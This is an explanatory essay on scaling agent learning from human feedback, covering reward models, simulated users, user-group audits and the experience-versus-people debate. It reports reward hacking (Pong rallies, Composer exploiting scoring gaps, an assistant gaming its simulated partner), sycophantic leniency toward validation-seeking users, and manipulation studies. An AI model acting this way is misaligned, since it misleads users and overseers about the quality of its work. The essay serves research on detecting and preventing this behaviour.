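Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but neither removes the cause. In the Reddit experiment, models trained with 50% validation-seekers were already more lenient after 30 of the 100 training steps. Models trained without validation-seekers stayed about as lenient as the original model, however far they had moved from it in other respects. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising undeserved approval directly, but the results varied too much between runs for them to recommend it.

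The choice of algorithm can also help. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five answers to the same message, so a well-behaved model seldom produces a harmful answer for training to reinforce. The original study picked the ten best of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful answer more influence. The five-answer method's protection comes from earlier safety training, since two models without that training heavily exploited susceptible users. A more cautious option is to keep users' ratings out of the reward and use them only to rank answers, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta.

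#### Audits by user group

An average over all users can hide serious harm to 2% of them, and a benchmark without personal details may never trigger the behaviour. An audit can send the same request with different user profiles and compare the answers. This would catch a model that singles people out, but not one that has become more lenient with everybody. Zhang and colleagues recommend catching the second kind by testing the model separately on users who are at fault and users who aren't, including some who ask for honesty. They also want developers to report the mix of users in training, which developers could adjust by adding users who reward disagreement.

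Auditors may find it easier to see what a model has learned if the lesson is written in words. Biddulph and Carroll applied the same flawed rewards to a program that rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights alone. The new instructions usually described the exploit openly, and deleting those lines made the model use it less. However, in most of these runs they explicitly asked the program to look for exploits, and in two of the three settings no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. An exploit that is hard to put into words could therefore escape such an audit.

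Testing for persuasion also requires real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions change, neither of which users' ratings alone would measure.

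## What has to hold for such learning to scale

A standard training run for an Atari agent covers 200 million frames, which at 60 frames a second take about 926 hours to watch, or 23 working weeks. A trainer who pressed a button every two seconds would give 1,800 signals an hour and nearly 1.7 million over the whole run. Nobody does this, so an agent that learns a demanding task from people needs some way to reduce the feedback each person must give. It can start out competent, as the CerealBar follower did after training on recorded games. A substitute for the person, such as a reward model, can provide the feedback. Or many people can share the work, as Cursor's users do through their ordinary use of the product.

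The argument that agents will keep improving as more people use them has six premises:

1. People give more signals as they use an agent more.
2. Each signal contains enough information to learn from.
3. The human time behind each improvement falls.
4. What an agent learns from one person helps it with others.
5. People can judge what the agent does.
6. Stronger optimisation does not spoil the signal.

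Strength in one of these conditions can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, having many signals can compensate for noise in them, but not for people misjudging the agent's work.

### More users, but less feedback from each

Total feedback grows with the number of users, but each person tends to contribute less. This problem appeared decades ago in interactive evolution, in which a person repeatedly picks the best of several machine-made pictures or tunes and the program breeds new ones from them. People tired quickly, so designers had to use few evaluations and small populations. The artist Karl Sims worked around this limit with an installation whose floor sensors let many visitors choose which animated forms would survive.

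Metz and colleagues include the trainer's exhaustion and knowledge in their formal description of feedback, along with the states of the interface and the agent. Few algorithms have a term for the trainer's exhaustion or knowledge, so most treat feedback from a tired trainer like any other feedback.

Feedback also fades when people are satisfied, as it did with Cobot's keenest users. That does little harm until the agent meets something new. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* plans for such a decline. In its Atari experiments, the rate of human comparisons after T steps is roughly proportional to

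5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000),

so it halves after 5 million steps and drops to one eleventh after 50 million. The remaining trickle lets the reward model keep up as the agent reaches new parts of the game. Real contractors worked at uneven rates, though, which may be one reason why their comparisons sometimes taught the agent less than simulated ones did.

Longer tasks further reduce the supply of user comments. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If a user comments once per task, replacing 27 one-hour tasks with one 27-hour task cuts the comments from 27 to 1.

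Jackson and colleagues expect that Cursor users may soon return to the agent only every few hours. They see an advantage in this, because users will then judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That will make it clearer what users think of the work, but harder to tell which of the agent's many steps deserves the credit or blame.

### How much noise volume can absorb

Suppose a share p of users are satisfied, and a program reads each reaction correctly with probability q. It will record satisfaction in

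pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

of cases. A rise in p therefore shows up reduced by the factor 2q − 1, and the number of reactions it takes to detect the rise grows by about 1 / (2q − 1)².

If a new version raises satisfaction from 50% to 51% and the program reads every reaction correctly, an ordinary statistical test needs about 39,000 reactions to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The test needs four times as many if the program reads 75% of reactions correctly, and a hundred times as many, or about 3.9 million, if it reads 55% correctly. A game study with a hundred players will never collect that many, though a product like Tab could within a day.

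The same problem is harder in training, because researchers have to find out which of many small changes helped. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from Composer's users is noisy even with fresh data, and that they need large batches to see progress.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random. If users reliably thank an assistant for confident wrong answers, more reactions only increase the program's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

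### Stand-ins for the person

#### A model of people's choices

The 2017 Atari experiments showed how much human time a reward model can save. The agent plays, the reward model scores every step, and now and then a person compares two clips of one to two seconds. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its 25 steps. Three copies of the reward model learn from different samples of the comparisons, and the program asks people about pairs on which the copies disagree most. (This is a crude guide, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.)

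For each of seven games, people made 5,500 comparisons between clips of the agent's play, which took about five hours. The clips add up to 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. Each step covers four frames, so at 60 frames per second, about five hours of human time were enough for 926 hours of play.

On most of the games, the agent learned from human feedback about as well as it did from simulated comparisons that were always correct, or slightly less well. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking another car. Each game had only one run with human feedback. A run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage, so the two costs were already comparable.

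The labellers were contractors, but a model can also stand in for users' reactions, which reduces the feedback needed from users. Meta, for example, has models that predict whether a user will continue a chat.

#### An imitation of one trainer

GUIDE, the system in which a trainer rates the agent with the mouse, replaces the trainer with a second network halfway through. During the ten minutes of live feedback, this network learns to predict the trainer's score f from the situation s and the action a by reducing the difference between f and its estimate Ĥ(s, a). GUIDE sets aside one episode in five to check that the network isn't just memorising. The network then supplies the scores for the next ten minutes without the trainer.

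Zhang and colleagues report success rates in the maze games up to 30% higher than the same algorithm achieved without human feedback. The agents also matched the algorithms without feedback in half the training time. The imitation's scores look sensible on new episodes, but its contribution is unknown because the study doesn't compare it with a trainer who stays for all twenty minutes, or with no scores in the second half.

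Such a copy of the trainer may also become outdated. It assumes that a trainer's score depends only on the situation and the action, but the virtual dog experiment showed that people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. A copy made after ten minutes would keep applying the trainer's standards from that point, while a real trainer would start to expect more. Even if the copy worked perfectly, this design would only double the training from each minute of human time, whereas the Atari reward model multiplied it by about 185.

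#### Simulated users

A simulated user replaces more of the person, because it also has to want something, ask for it and react to the agent. The usual way to make one is to tell a language model to play a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent. People and GPT-4o behaved quite differently as customers:

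| Share of messages | GPT-4o as the customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Trying a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, outcomes and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The human participants were also playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulations even more.

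Other researchers have found the same tendency, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents. Using a better language model isn't an easy remedy. Naous and colleagues found in 2025 that better assistants don't make better simulated users, and in most of the model families that Zhou and colleagues tested, general ability did not reliably predict realism. When Zhou's team told a simulated user to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

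In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that learns from simulated users gets better with real ones. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model playing a role. Another was the same model, further trained on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Two other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, and chose the better answer at each turn.

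People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one in 50.6% of choices, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users in 58.1%. When the imitation used a model about twice the size, its assistant's win rate against the untrained version rose from 68% to 75% on requests from real users, but a larger role-player made no significant difference. The choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and had no clear effect in maths and coding, where there is usually a right answer.

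These findings seem to conflict with one of Zhou and colleagues' results. UserLM, a small model also trained on real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with complicated instructions. Their tasks require a simulated customer to follow a detailed brief, whereas the users that Suh and colleagues simulated had only a general aim. A simulated user can therefore be useful for training in open conversation even if it plays a customer poorly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) mentions a project called CUE that checks whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real interactions.

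The better kind of simulated user needs a large record of real conversations, so it gets more training out of human interaction but doesn't replace it. Suh and colleagues used messages people sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, so somebody has to keep collecting new conversations.

#### Practice between comments

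An agent can also get more from each comment by practising. Tan and colleagues developed a method for tasks with a single piece of feedback, in which the agent repeats a task several times and marks its own attempts. On their research tasks, it did nearly as well after 500 comments as an agent without this practice did after 1,800. Results improved as the number of extra attempts rose from three to seven, then levelled off at about seven or eight. The commenters were simulated, so the saving could be smaller with real users.

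All these savings have to offset the growing number of attempts needed to find each mistake as an agent improves. A trainer will see ten failures in about 100 attempts if the agent fails one time in ten, but will need about 10,000 attempts if it fails one time in a thousand. This may hardly matter to a company whose customers supply the attempts, but it raises costs for a researcher who pays trainers.

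### Lessons for one person and lessons for everyone

Scale helps much less with personal tastes than with general faults. Suppose a million users each react ten times to long answers. The ten million reactions together give the average approval rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, but one user's ten reactions give that user's rate only to within about 31 points.

A program needs less feedback to learn what someone wants when the feedback is in words. Someone can write in one message that a recipe should be vegan, while a program that had only thumbs-down ratings might need dozens to work that out. Learning from groups also helps, since people who work together often want similar things. Jackson and colleagues are looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose ways of writing code differ from the average.

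Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot that arrives trained but still has to learn where its new owners keep things and what they don't want it to do. Most of what it knows can come from other homes, but not these details. User-specific feedback is also common in chat logs, where only about half of the feedback contained something that would apply to everyone with the same request.

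### Judging work above one's own level

People can train agents that outplay them because judging a performance is usually easier than producing it. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They could hardly have demonstrated the movement by controlling each joint.

But judging also takes skill, even in simple games. Participants in the GUIDE experiment took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and spatial reasoning, and those who scored higher trained better agents. Scores on puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well the agents did. In an experiment with Atari games, people compared short clips of play after they had been told to play each game for five minutes. In Qbert, the agent trained on their feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the clips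 were confusing.

The difficulty grows once the agent is better than the person judging it. A strong chess program may give up its queen for an attack that wins twenty moves later. A casual player rating each move would mark the sacrifice as bad, and training would teach the program to avoid the best move in the game. The same player can easily see who won. Feedback on outcomes therefore remains useful after feedback on single steps has become harmful, which suits the longer tasks that Cursor expects.

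Many outcomes are harder to judge than the result of a chess game. A user who spends half an hour reviewing work that would take a skilled person 27 hours can check only a small part of it closely, and paid judges have approved programs that looked correct but weren't. Models can't always replace human judges either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed new tests for AI systems that METR's staff did not find useful.

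### Pressure on the signal

A stronger search exploits the same flaw in a reward far more often. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits the flaw and gets the top score. A program that writes four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick such an answer about 0.4% of the time, while a program that writes a thousand will do so about 63% of the time.

In the 2017 experiments, when the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The comparisons covered only the agent's early play, so the reward model captured only part of what winning requires. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevented this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations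 and got better-than-human play in two of nine games without using the games' scores, but they still ran into reward hacking.

Simulated users are subject to the same pressure. The assistant that trained with the role-player raised its score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It scored only 72.9 with the simulator that imitated real users, and real people saw no improvement.

Fresh feedback from real users is the best protection, because it shows how people react to what the agent does now. It doesn't protect against gaps in the scoring rules, such as those that Composer exploited, or against an agent that learns to please or mislead its users. This premise is therefore not true in general, but a company can keep it roughly true for a while by collecting new reactions, watching for odd behaviour and fixing the reward.

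### The case for experience over human judgement

If human judgement is scarce, suffers quickly from fatigue and breaks down under pressure, perhaps agents should learn mainly from their own experience, as Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can't take an agent much beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out. In their view, experience has neither limit, because an agent produces more of it by acting, and that experience becomes more advanced as the agent does.

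Silver and Sutton object to human ratings given before anyone has carried out the plan being rated. Such ratings are predictions of the plan's results, and an agent that learns from them can't discover a plan that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the results themselves. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step.

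People would still set the goals. A user might ask for help with fitness, and the agent would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. For someone learning Spanish, the reward could be based on exam results. If the user were unhappy with the outcome, the agent would adjust which measurements the reward uses, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning.

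Recent progress supports Silver and Sutton in areas where a program can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures that mainly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Silver and Sutton's proposal is weakest in how it gets from measurements to what a person wants. An agent rewarded for a user's daily step count may push the user to walk on an injured ankle, and Silver and Sutton don't explain in detail how the user's complaint would correct the reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to their essay, argues that people also learn a great deal from one another through language, which an account based on reward leaves out.

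### The case for people as the main source

Jin and colleagues hold that models should learn from their conversations with users. The strongest form of the argument is that only people know what they want. No instrument can measure whether a eulogy suits the family or whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked for it. Users also make requests that no designer would have thought of, and they object where the current model fails. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to build a faithful copy of a programmer's computer than of the programmer.

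Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that automatic checks can miss what people care about. In their customer-service tasks, a program checked whether the final database matched the expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the people or the check could be wrong. Some participants may have missed a faulty booking, and others had found a legitimate solution that the check didn't allow for. Earlier audits had also found mistakes in the tasks.

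The argument is less convincing about how large the gains would be. Jin and colleagues predict major gains from a live loop, but they trained on a fixed set of old conversations. Cursor has run such a loop, but the two measures of users' reactions that it published for Composer improved by only about 2% and 3%.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake tasted good as feedback from the world, because the person has eaten the cake. By that standard, a programmer who keeps an edit or a player who wins a round with the agent's help also supplies experience. Silver and Sutton object to feedback from labellers who judge an output without experiencing its results, such as a recipe they have only read.

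The main disagreement is over how much human feedback an agent needs for each hour of independent practice. In mathematics it already needs almost none, because a program can check the proof. In chats about grief, it may need a reaction to nearly every conversation. Most tasks fall between these two, so automatic checks will probably supply most of the updates, while people's reactions remain the best evidence of whether the checks measure the right thing.

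### How firm each condition is

| Condition | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Signals grow with use | Popular products collect millions of reactions a day, but each person's feedback fades and longer tasks bring fewer comments | Firm for popular products, weak for a single trainer or very long tasks |
| Each signal is informative enough | Button presses improved the CerealBar follower about as much as recorded games did; complaints in chat gave mixed results | Firm in games, uncertain in chat |
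| Human time per improvement falls | A reward model needed feedback on under 1% of Atari play; Suh and colleagues got gains only from simulated users based on real messages | Firm for reward models in games, early for simulated users |
| Lessons from one person help others | About half of real chat feedback applied to everyone with the same request | Fairly firm for general faults, weak for personal tastes |
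| People can judge the work | Trainers have taught agents to outplay them, but judges have approved faulty programs after brief checks | Firm when results are quick and visible, weak otherwise |
| Optimisation does not spoil the signal | Endless rallies in Pong, Composer's broken tool calls, and an assistant that improved only with its simulated partner | False without fresh feedback and regular repairs to the reward |
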